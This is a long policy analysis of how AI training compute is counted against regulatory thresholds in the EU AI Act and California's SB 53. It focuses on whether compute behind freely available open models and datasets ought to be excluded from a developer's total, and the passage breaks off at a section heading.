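# Open resources in AI compute accounting: what is left out of the count, and how that changes regulation

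## Compute thresholds and how training compute is counted

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to produce an artificial intelligence (AI) model. The usual unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, in the number format that most AI training uses. Several AI laws set a compute threshold, for instance 10^25 FLOP, and place extra duties on the developers of models above it, such as testing the models for dangerous capabilities or reporting serious incidents to a regulator.

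A law that sets a compute threshold has to define which operations count toward it. This is difficult because many developers start with a model or dataset that someone else used compute to produce and then gave away. Whether developers must count that earlier compute can decide whether the law applies to them. One proposal is to exclude it whenever anyone could have obtained the model or dataset for free. Judging that proposal requires knowing how training works, why legislators chose compute as their measure, and how developers calculate the total.

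### Training, fine-tuning and open weights

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in a fixed architecture. During training, the model receives text and predicts what comes next, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The text is split into tokens, each a word or part of a word.

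Pre-training is the long first run of this process, on a very large and varied body of text, and it gives the model its general abilities. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller, selected set of examples, for instance to make the model follow instructions or handle legal documents. At this stage developers also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. Everything after pre-training is commonly called post-training.

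Training produces a file of parameters. If the developer publishes that file, the model is open-weight, whatever its licence says and whether or not the training data is public. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, or resume training where the developer stopped, without paying to repeat the pre-training.

Compute in this sense is a total number of operations (FLOP), which is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, measured in FLOP per second. An Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres in the early 2020s, has a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second. At that speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP is more than 50,000 times that amount.

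### Why laws use compute

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give six reasons for using compute in regulation. The most important, and by their own account perhaps the most controversial, is that compute correlates with risk. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, between the compute used to train a model and its loss, which measures its prediction error. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if misused, and more people come to rely on it, so its failures matter more.

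Training compute can also be estimated before training starts, when there is not yet a model whose capabilities could be tested. Developers can calculate it from the planned size of the model and the dataset, and companies do this anyway because a state-of-the-art run can occupy tens of thousands of chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) ask developers to estimate the total before the large pre-training run begins, and to notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate reaches the 10^25 threshold.

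Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a cloud company that rents out the chips can check it without seeing the model or its data. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold gets a weaker model if its methods stay the same, whereas it might lower a benchmark score on purpose and lose very little.

Heim and Koessler estimate that the computation for a training run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million, and for 10^26 about $70 million. They assume an optimistic rental price and exclude salaries and all compute beyond the pre-training run. Few university groups or small firms can spend that much on one model, so most fall below a high threshold. This protection weakens as computation gets cheaper. According to figures they cite, the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles roughly every 2.1 years. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*,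 from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 above 10^26.

The main weakness of compute as a regulatory measure is that it tracks risk only indirectly. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capabilities, and capabilities with risk, but none of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, so increasingly capable models can stay below a fixed threshold. Post-training can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, while adding few operations to the count. California's legislature acknowledged part of this problem in the findings of SB 53, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), which accept that models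 from smaller companies or behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. Heim and Koessler therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter that brings a model to the regulator's attention, with evaluations of the model then determining which safeguards it needs. They compare this with the EU's Digital Services Act, under which an online platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the systemic risks it creates.

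### The two formulas

Developers can estimate training compute from the model's design or from hardware usage. The Commission accepts either approach, or any other, as long as the developer believes the estimate is accurate to within 30%.

The design-based estimate, for a standard language model, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is the training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is a rule of thumb: each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the training program works out the correction. The formula suits large dense transformers. A transformer is the architecture behind nearly all current language models, and a dense one uses every parameter for every token.

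One of the Commission's examples is a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12), or about 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP. A smaller model can use more compute if it trains on enough tokens. Another model on the same list has only 600 million parameters but trained on 36 trillion tokens, which comes to 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The Commission also counts tokens each time they are repeated, so a third model's 164 passes over 61 billion tokens count as about 10 trillion tokens.

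The hardware-based estimate is

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the time they run in seconds, H their peak speed in FLOP per second, and U their utilisation, meaning the share of that peak they achieve in practice. The Commission's example here is an image generator that took 200,000 chip-hours on A100s. That is 7.2 × 10^8 seconds of chip time, which stands for N × L. With a peak of 300 trillion FLOP per second and a utilisation of 50%, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which the Commission rounds to 10^23. This method requires no knowledge of the model's architecture, only records of chip use, which is why a cloud company can check the figure from outside.

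Neither formula specifies which runs to add together. Recital 111, in the explanatory preamble to the EU's AI Act, includes pre-training, the generation of synthetic data (training data that an AI model produces) and fine-tuning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. They argue that the scaling laws describe only pre-training, that re-measuring a model after every round of fine-tuning would be impractical, and that fine-tuning uses little compute, usually around 1% of the pre-training amount and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of. Those percentages date from 2024, and the share has probably grown since, as developers have moved more of their effort into reinforcement learning. This weakens the argument from size. The argument about re-measurement still holds, particularly when people unconnected to the original developer do the fine-tuning.

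### The thresholds in force

Three thresholds matter for the rest of the discussion, two from the EU and one from California.

The lowest threshold, 10^23 FLOP, comes from the Commission's guidelines, which are not binding but set out how the Commission will interpret the AI Act when enforcing it. The Commission will normally treat a model as general-purpose if it is above 10^23 FLOP and can generate text, speech, or images or video from a text prompt. However, a speech-transcription system trained with 10^24 FLOP would fall outside the category if it can do nothing else, and an unusually versatile model below the threshold could fall inside it. The provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, though open release can lift some of these duties.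 The category is broad. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported, when the guidelines came out, that the research organisation Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models of this size.

The AI Act itself contains the second threshold, 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a model above this threshold is as capable as the most advanced models and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the EU. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including with adversarial tests), assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. A provider can contest the presumption, but the duties continue while the Commission considers the case. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic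 risk.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, sets its threshold at 10^26 training operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and modifications as well as the initial training, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer, *California's SB 53*. Every developer of a model that meets the threshold must publish a transparency report before deployment and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework each year that explains how they handle catastrophic risks. Penalties go up to $1 million per violation.

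The California statute took effect on 1 January 2026. In the EU, the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 and postponed many of its rules for AI systems in high-risk uses such as recruitment. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. On 29 August the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers, including more than 30 companies that had not published their training summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

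The thresholds are less settled than the duties. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update from the end of July, still gives 10^23 as the current figure. The 10^25 threshold is under more pressure. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported in February that a review of it was among the Commission's priorities for the year. Two months later, Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. The threshold appears to be unchanged.

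### Whose compute

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens and publishes the weights. By the first formula, the training takes 9 × 10^24 FLOP. A company downloads the model and trains it on another 4 trillion tokens, which adds 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The second formula gives the same figure if the company uses 2,000 Nvidia H100 chips for four weeks, at a peak speed of 989 trillion FLOP per second and 50% utilisation. The company's model has taken 1.14 × 10^25 FLOP in total.

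The company is a downstream modifier, meaning it alters a model that another developer made. Its own compute is 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the EU's 10^25 threshold. If it must also count the upstream compute, which the laboratory used, the total is above the threshold. The formulas work with or without upstream compute, since D can be 4 trillion tokens or 19 trillion, and N × L can cover only the company's chips or the laboratory's as well. Counting only pre-training leaves the same choice. If the company's run is fine-tuning, its total is zero without the upstream compute and 9 × 10^24 FLOP with it. A legal rule therefore has to specify whether upstream compute counts, and the EU has written a separate test for modified models.

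The right number to count also depends on the threshold's purpose. If compute is used because it tracks capability, the total is the better number, since both training runs contribute to the model's abilities. If the threshold is meant to exempt small developers, the better number is the compute the company paid for, which at Heim and Koessler's prices is about $1.7 million out of some $8 million. For a developer that trains its model from scratch, the two numbers are the same.

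## What an open-resource exclusion leaves out

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes that developers leave upstream compute out of their total when they got the model or dataset for free. Its seven principles cover the money and compute that go into a model. The three wrote them without a particular law in mind and take no position on how high a threshold should be. Casper and Bailey are researchers at MIT and Stanford. Schreier works at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI and funds the other two.

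### The principle and its wording

Under the principle on open resources, developers should count the compute they directly incur "through their activities, purchases, and partnerships" and leave out the compute that went into "open resources that developers obtain for free from others". The principle's heading adds that these resources must be "pre-existing". The stated reasons are that records of the compute behind open resources are often missing, and that anyone can already access the capabilities those resources provide.

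Even without open resources, the count is broad. Casper and colleagues define development as curating data, training models, testing them and building the software that surrounds them. They exclude human labour, day-to-day operations and hardware purchases. If a developer pays a contractor to generate training data with an AI model, the compute the contractor uses counts. Companies in a formal partnership count as one developer, so they cannot lower the total by splitting the work.

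This exclusion is in tension with another of the seven principles, under which developers should count all the compute that goes into a model, however indirectly. That includes compute for experimental versions the developer later discards and, in distillation, for training the teacher model whose outputs a student model learns to reproduce. Casper and colleagues give DeepSeek-V3 as an example of what they call myopic accounting. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported direct development costs of less than $6 million for the model. By their account, V3 owed much of its ability to distillation from a stronger DeepSeek model, R1, and the reported figure left out the cost of training R1.

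The two principles do not strictly contradict each other, because both concern what the developer itself spends, but the reasoning behind them conflicts. The argument for including R1 in V3's count is that the teacher was integral to the student's capabilities, which would be just as true if another company had trained R1. DeepSeek released R1's weights in January 2025. A rival that then distilled a model from them would count the operations it spent on running R1 but not those used to train it, so two students could learn the same things from the same teacher and have very different totals.

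### Three counting rules

The total compute behind a model is

C_total = C_up + C_own

where C_up is the upstream compute behind the starting models or data, and C_own is the developer's own, including what it buys or obtains through a partner. With a threshold T, a law can treat the two parts in three ways:

- **Exclusion:** the duties begin when C_own exceeds T.
- **Full count:** the duties begin when C_up + C_own exceeds T.
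- **Secondary threshold:** if the starting model is already above T, the duties begin when C_own exceeds a separate, lower limit S. Otherwise T applies to C_own alone.

Casper and colleagues mention the secondary threshold as an option for open models that have already passed the main one. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. They see why regulators might want such a rule, but they don't recommend for or against it.

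The table applies the three rules to four imaginary developers. T is 10^25 FLOP, and S is set at 3 × 10^24 FLOP for illustration. The larger starting model has 400 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Developer | Upstream compute | Own compute | Exclusion | Full count | Secondary threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a model from scratch | 0 | 1.14 × 10^25 | Above | Above | Above |
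| Trains a mid-sized open model on 4 trillion more tokens | 9 × 10^24 | 2.4 × 10^24 | Below | Above | Below |
| Fine-tunes the larger model on 100 million tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 2.4 × 10^20 | Below | Above | Below |
| Trains the larger model on 4 trillion more tokens | 3.6 × 10^25 | 9.6 × 10^24 | Below | Above | Above |

A practical problem with the full count is that the developer that fine-tunes on 100 million tokens would have the same duties as the laboratory that used 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, even though the fine-tuning takes only about as much compute as one A100 chip can supply in nine days at peak speed. Every hobbyist who adjusts that model would have the same duties too. The exclusion errs the other way, because a developer that adds 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP to a model already far above the threshold has no duties. A secondary threshold separates this developer from the one that fine-tunes on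 100 million tokens, but it misses the developer with the mid-sized model, whose total compute is exactly the same as that of the developer that started from scratch.

How much the exclusion matters depends on how much capability a given amount of extra training adds, which varies widely. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a counterpart that OpenAI trained further to reason step by step. With a small amount of extra compute, the score rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems. Some of the gain came from letting the model think for longer before it answered, and Epoch AI stresses that reasoning training depends on a strong base model. OpenAI used its own base model, but a developer can apply the same kind of training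 to a downloaded one. The developer's own compute would then be a very poor guide to what the finished model can do. A secondary threshold would help only if legislators set it low enough to cover such small training runs, and it would then also cover much harmless fine-tuning.

### What counts as open, free and obtained from others

An exclusion also needs a definition of an open resource, and ordinary usage offers little help. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* notes that "open source" and "open weights" have merged into "open models", and that few people in the AI community know exactly how the two differ. The European Open Source AI Index assesses each model on separate items, such as its weights, training data, code, documentation and licence, instead of giving it a single label. Most of these items are irrelevant to the exclusion, which depends only on whether the particular resource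 the developer used is available to anyone for free.

With datasets, "open" often describes the legal status of the contents. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, all of it in the public domain or under open licences. Two models of 7 billion parameters trained on this text performed comparably to models such as Llama 1 and 2 of the same size, which had similar training budgets but learned from unlicensed text. Competitive training on openly licensed data is therefore possible, at least at that size. But free availability seems a better test for the exclusion than open licensing, because many datasets are free to download although nobody has cleared the rights to everything in them. If the exclusion required open licences for the contents, developers would have to count the compute that others spent on filtering such datasets, and a compute rule would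 end up regulating the use of copyrighted material.

If a model's licence forbids commercial use, a university can train on the weights for free, but a company building a product has to negotiate a paid licence. "Obtain for free" probably means free to the particular developer, so the university would leave out the upstream compute and the company would count it. The rule would also have to require developers to comply with the licence. Otherwise, a company that ignored the terms and paid nothing would have a lower count than one that paid.

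A user cap raises the same issue on a smaller scale. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for separate permission. Read literally, a requirement that "anyone" can obtain the model would disqualify Llama 3 even for a two-person start-up, because a few very large companies need permission to use it. If the regulator judges each developer separately, the start-up gets the exclusion and the very large companies do not.

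**Gated downloads and leaks.** Some publishers ask people to fill in a form before they download a model. The model is still open in any useful sense if everyone who fills in the form gets the file, but a publisher that chooses among applicants is sharing the model privately. In early 2023, Meta gave the original LLaMA only to approved researchers for non-commercial work. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights publicly.

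After LLaMA leaked, anyone could download it for free, but without Meta's permission. Casper and colleagues do not discuss leaks, and their wording could support either counting or excluding a leaked model. "Openly available" might describe one, but they say that one purpose of the principle is to focus on proprietary resources, and a leaked model is still proprietary. The argument that anyone can already reach the capability applies to a leak about as well as to an official release, so a regulator who cares only about what the public can do would exclude the leaked model. But there is a good reason to count it, because a developer should not be able to lower its total by using stolen weights. The compute used to train the leaked model may be secret, but Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates where exact numbers are unavailable.

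**Paid access to an open model.** Developers can also use an open model without downloading it, by paying a hosting company to run it and sending requests through an application programming interface (API). The computation used to generate the answers counts, because the developer buys it. At two operations per parameter per token, generating a trillion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP. If the model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about 45 times as much. The exclusion leaves out the training compute even though the developer pays the host, because the weights were free to download.

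A developer that uses a closed model again buys only answers. Casper and colleagues want the developer to count the operations used to produce those answers, estimating them from the market price of compute if the provider does not disclose the figure. They do not address whether any of the closed model's training should also count. The exemption cannot apply, because the model is not open, but it is a stretch to claim that a customer "directly incurs" the training of a product it only queries.

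The same gap appears when access is illegitimate. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes developers who gain covert or indirect access to a model and train a student model on its outputs, often in breach of the provider's terms. The student's capability depends partly on how many outputs they collect and how much compute they have for training. Neither quantity includes the compute used to train the original model, which is not an open resource and which the student's developer did not pay for.

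A laboratory might give unreleased weights to a few selected firms at no charge. If the laboratory and the firms have a formal partnership, Casper and colleagues treat them as one developer and count all the compute. Without a contract, the recipient has neither incurred the compute nor used an open resource, so the principle neither counts the compute nor excludes it. The sensible default for weights is to count the compute behind them unless the exemption covers it. Otherwise, a private gift would lower the recipient's total as much as a public release would, without benefiting the public. The same default would not work for purchased answers, because a customer that bought a few thousand of them would have to add the provider's entire training run to its own total.

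**Withdrawn resources.** A publisher may withdraw a dataset after developers have trained on it. If the regulator judged openness on the day of the count, the withdrawal would raise those developers' totals even though they had done nothing, and a publisher could push a competitor over a threshold by deleting a file. Judging openness on the day of the download is fairer, provided the developer keeps a dated record of the terms. Casper and colleagues want developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report, which could include this record.

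Casper and colleagues do not specify whether a "pre-existing" resource must exist before the project begins or only before the developer uses it. If it must exist before the project begins, a developer would have to count an open dataset that someone else published halfway through a project lasting many months. The phrase "from others" is also unclear. Taken alone, it would keep a developer's own open releases in the count indefinitely, but the suggested look-back rule covers only releases from roughly the six months before development starts, which implies that older ones are not counted.

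### The Frontier Model Forum's brief

Casper and colleagues knew of only one earlier set of public guidelines for this kind of accounting, *Measuring Training Compute*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that speaks for large AI companies. The Forum's *Publications* page dates the brief to 2 May 2024, eighteen days before the Forum announced that Meta, then the most prominent American publisher of open-weight models, was joining.

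The February 2025 version of the Casper paper says it agrees with the Forum on one point, that developers may use practical approximations. It then criticises the Forum for letting developers omit recomputed operations and discarded versions, and for counting only models trained together as a single whole. A later version adds the claim that the Forum supports excluding open resources. The Forum's brief does not support that claim, because none of its recommendations mentions open resources or distinguishes compute used by the developer from compute used by others.

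The nearest passage is the Frontier Model Forum's recommendation that developers who combine several independently trained models and then train the result further treat it as one model "with all the resulting computation". "Resulting" might refer only to the final joint training, but the more natural reading includes the runs that produced the components. Suppose a developer combines two open models that were trained with 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP, then uses another 2 × 10^24 for joint training. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP on the natural reading, but only 2 × 10^24 if the open models' compute is excluded.

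The Forum's general reasoning also points towards counting upstream compute. It treats compute as a proxy for capability, and it excludes discarded versions because the final model does not explicitly contain information from them. By contrast, everything a developer adds to an open base model builds on what that model learned. But the Forum may not have considered the question. Its recommendations seem meant for companies that train their own base models and so rarely have upstream compute of this kind to count. The brief therefore does not support the exclusion, and it is only weak evidence against it.

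The two proposals also differ on discarded work, which Casper and colleagues count and the Forum does not. If the developer in the example had spent a further 3 × 10^24 FLOP on versions it later discarded, its total under the exclusion would rise to 5 × 10^24, while the Forum's figure would stay at 1.1 × 10^25.

### Open inputs and open releases

Some laws also favour openness in a different way, by relieving developers of certain duties if they release their finished model openly. This open-release exemption is easy to confuse with the exclusion, because supporters of open models may want both and the same model can be involved in each.

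The exclusion depends on what a developer started from. A company that trains a downloaded model on medical records and sells access to the result can leave the upstream compute out of its total, even if it never publishes its own weights. The EU's AI Act separately exempts general-purpose models released under free and open-source licences from some documentation duties, but this exemption doesn't change the compute total. The provider of Apertus, an openly released model of this kind from the Swiss AI Initiative, still has to disclose what the model trained on, and the Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) follows the European Commission's template for that purpose. A developer that trains from scratch and then publishes the weights may qualify for the exemption, but it has no upstream compute to exclude.

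## The argument from missing records

Casper and colleagues' first reason for the exclusion is that the provenance records of open models and datasets, which document where they came from, are "often inconsistent". This reason depends on the premise that a rule can fairly ask developers to count only the compute they can find out about. The conclusion is that developers should leave the compute out because that information is often missing for open models and datasets.

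Even if both premises are true, they support a narrower rule than the one Casper and colleagues propose. They justify leaving out compute when nobody can establish the amount, but the proposed exclusion also applies when a model's publisher has reported the exact figure. The argument therefore depends on how often the figure is missing and whether a developer can estimate it instead, and both differ between weights and data.

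### How good the records are

Casper and colleagues cite two works that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) also describes. In 2019, Mitchell and colleagues proposed model cards, short documents that set out a model's performance, limitations and ethical considerations. In 2023, Longpre and others at the Data Provenance Initiative reported that many datasets lack explicit licence documentation, and that permissive labels can conflict with the terms of the underlying sources. As *Permissive-Washing* describes them, neither work establishes how often the compute behind an open resource is unknown.

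For their own audit, Jewitt and colleagues started from the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, in August 2025. They kept those that at least one user had "liked", along with the models these derived from, which left 152,246. They could link only 39,942 of them, about 26%, to an identifiable training dataset, even when they accepted a dataset listed for any of a model's ancestors. They could not find a match for almost a fifth of the dataset names in the model cards.

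Standard formats for recording this information exist, including "AI bills of materials", which are machine-readable lists of what went into a model. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026) reports that these lists are hard to produce because the required data is missing. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), which covers about 97,500 of these lists, also reports that provenance and datasets are often incompletely documented on Hugging Face.

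Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of Hugging Face downloads going to models with disclosed, available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. By contrast, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports that more than 90% of a sample of 100 model cards covered "compute requirements". But that phrase could refer to the hardware a user needs to run the model, which doesn't show how much compute was used to train it.

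### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The clearest evidence on training compute concerns large companies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on what they disclose about their flagship models, using 100 yes-or-no criteria. Of these, 34 concern the resources that went into the model, 30 the model itself and 36 its distribution and use. Seven companies submitted reports, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents. Two people scored every criterion independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond before the scores became final.

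The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. The two scores are not directly comparable, because 55 of the criteria were new, only nine stayed the same, and the group of companies changed. *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Stanford HAI's own summary, includes the same caution about individual results such as Meta's drop from 60 to 31. Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, which publishes its weights, reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure in 2025.

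On average, companies met 26% of the criteria on compute and 15% of those on the properties of their training data. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, disclosed the compute for the final training run. Writer's flagship is closed, so IBM was the only one of the five companies with an open-weight flagship to publish the figure needed for a full count. The five scored higher on average than the closed developers, but IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, which Wan and colleagues rank among the most influential open developers, averaged 30.

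These results seem to confirm the second premise, but a developer can often estimate a model's compute without a published figure. The formula C ≈ 6 × P × D requires only the number of parameters (P) and the number of training tokens (D). Anyone who has the weights can count the parameters, and four of the five open-weight companies disclosed the size of their training data. The exception, AI21 Labs, had the third-highest overall score of all 13 companies, so a good general record on transparency does not guarantee that an outsider can estimate the compute.

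### Estimating the compute behind open weights

Qwen3-32B, a dense open-weight model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a reasonably well-documented case. It has 32 billion parameters. *AI's Never Just One Thing*, a Hugging Face report on training costs, gives up to 36 trillion tokens as the amount of training data for models in this size range. With the full 36 trillion, the estimate is

C ≈ 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (36 × 10^12) ≈ 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP

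The European Commission defines its 30% margin as a share of the reported estimate, so the true figure could lie between 4.8 × 10^24 and 9.0 × 10^24, all below the EU's 10^25 threshold. Under a full count, a company that trained the model further could add about 16 trillion tokens before reaching the threshold, or about 5 trillion if the true figure is at the top of the range. These numbers cover only the tokens in the published count, and reinforcement learning would add to them.

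Estimates from cost are much less reliable. The Hugging Face report estimates that training Qwen3-32B cost about $16 million, extrapolating from OLMo 3.1, a better-documented model. At the report's price of $2 per hour for an H100 chip, that is 8 million chip-hours. With the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its own examples, the hardware formula gives 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the first estimate and above the threshold. The two methods agree only if utilisation was about 24%, which an outsider cannot check.

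The hardware method needs less guesswork when developers publish their chip-hours. The Commission used this method for two of its eight worked examples but still had to assume the utilisation.

Some publishers release weights without a token count. The Hugging Face report found no information about dataset size for GLM-4.7-Flash or for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. It is often still possible to tell which side of a threshold a model falls on. If OpenAI trained its 20-billion-parameter model on up to 36 trillion tokens, the run took at most about 4.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and later training stages would have to use more than that to bring the total to 10^25. This reasoning fails for larger models. A dense model with 400 billion parameters reaches 10^25 FLOP at about 4 trillion tokens, so a guess at the token count could easily put it on the wrong side of the threshold.

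A broader rule makes compute harder to estimate. A full count that treated upstream work as Casper and colleagues treat a developer's own work would include data preparation, experiments and discarded versions, none of which the 6 × P × D formula captures. IBM told Wan and colleagues that its Granite 3 8B model cost about $10 million, of which the final pre-training run took $2 million and data processing $4 million. At Writer, about 80% of the cost went on the final run. Shares of compute may differ from shares of cost, but the gap between the two companies suggests that no single multiplier would turn an estimate of the final run into a total for the whole project. The argument from missing records is therefore much stronger against a count of everything upstream than against a count of the final training run.

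### Tracing the compute behind open data

For data, the records needed to count compute often never existed. A dataset collected from the web contains text that people generated with language models, usually without a label. To count the compute behind that text, a developer would need to know which passages came from a model, which model produced them, and how many drafts people discarded. The Commission leaves out the compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data because such data may be indistinguishable from other public data.

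A rough calculation suggests that the omission is small. Suppose a tenth of a 15-trillion-token dataset came from models with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter per token, generating that text would take 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a model of the same size on the whole dataset would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 30 times as much. The real share of machine-written text is unknown, and the calculation leaves out discarded drafts and the training of the models that wrote the text.

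The argument doesn't extend to all open data. If a publisher names the model that generated a dataset and gives the number of tokens, a developer can estimate the generation compute as easily as it can for weights. The compute spent on filtering and cleaning is harder to estimate, because a finished dataset doesn't show how many times someone ran a classifier over the raw text. Open release doesn't fix this by itself, and the Commission points out that a model released under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data.

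### Estimates, defaults and what they cost

Casper and colleagues already accept estimates of the compute used to generate a closed model's answers, although closed developers disclose less than open ones about the resources they use. If missing records justified excluding compute from the count, closed models' compute would be excluded first. If an estimate is good enough for a closed model, a developer should be able to make one for Qwen3-32B.

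The 30% margin is only useful when the developer roughly knows the inputs. If the token count could be 5 trillion or 15 trillion, no single estimate is within 30% of both. A regulator can then supply a default value, as the Commission does when someone modifies a model and cannot find out or estimate its original compute. A regulator could also publish an estimate for each widely used base model. For example, a single estimate for Qwen3 8B could be used for all of the nearly 1,000 fine-tuned versions that users have reported on Hugging Face.

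Defaults also affect what publishers choose to record. The exclusion in effect sets the default at zero, so nobody has a reason to ask for a token count. A high default would make documented models more attractive to build on, but it would penalise developers for gaps that only the publisher can fill. The publisher may have lost interest in the model or be beyond the regulator's reach.

The main objection is that estimates take time, and small developers have the least to spare. Casper and colleagues themselves list regulatory burden among the drawbacks of rigorous accounting. The Chinese company Weibo made its VibeThinker model by fine-tuning Qwen-2.5-Math, a further-trained version of the general-purpose Qwen-2.5. The Hugging Face report estimates the compute cost of the base model at $410,000 and of the mathematical training at $25,000. Weibo disclosed $7,800 for the fine-tuning, and a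 few days of a lawyer's time could cost as much.

The burden depends on the threshold. VibeThinker has 1.5 billion parameters, and a model of that size would need more than 1,000 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. Weibo could rule that out in one line. But the Commission estimates 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP for a model of almost the same size trained on 18 trillion tokens, so with a 10^23 threshold, even someone who modifies a very small model would need a proper estimate. At 10^25, the burden falls mainly on small developers that start from large models, and a published official estimate for those models would remove most of it.

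Long chains of derivatives are a more serious problem. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), an analysis of 1.86 million Hugging Face models, describes "sprawling fine-tuning lineages", along which model cards tend to become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Published information also gets lost. Jewitt and colleagues found that only 27.59% of models trained on datasets with a full licence text and copyright notice kept the notice. Compute figures are probably passed on no more often, since no licence requires it. If each developer names its starting model four times out of five, a chain with three links is complete only about half the time.

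Estimation errors don't accumulate in the same way. If the estimate for every step is within 30% of the true value, so is the sum. A missing step makes the total too low, by an amount that depends on which step is missing. In VibeThinker's case, the original base model accounts for about 93% of the compute used in the whole chain, so a developer that knew only the last two steps would miss almost all of the total.

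The argument from missing records covers web text of unknown origin, datasets whose publishers did not record how they generated or filtered them, and derivatives that nobody can trace to a base model. If the base model is known but its token count is not, the argument applies only if the plausible range of compute includes the threshold. It does not justify excluding the final training run of a documented base model such as Qwen3-32B, and such runs can make up most of the upstream compute. To exclude them, Casper and colleagues have to rely on their other reason, that anyone can already use the model's capabilities.

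## The argument that open resources set a capability floor

Casper and colleagues' second reason for excluding open resources is that they "already provide a zero-effort capability floor". A capability floor is the level of capability that anyone can already reach with freely available resources. If a model that can write working malware is free to download, a developer that starts from it did not make that ability available, and regulating the developer will not take it away.

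They don't develop the argument any further. Written out in full, it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Anyone can already use an open resource.
2. Regulation should address what a developer adds to the capabilities already available.
3. So a developer should count only the compute it adds.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the compute a developer adds is a fair measure of the capability it adds. Most of the argument's problems come from this premise, although the two stated premises also need some qualification.

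### Marginal risk

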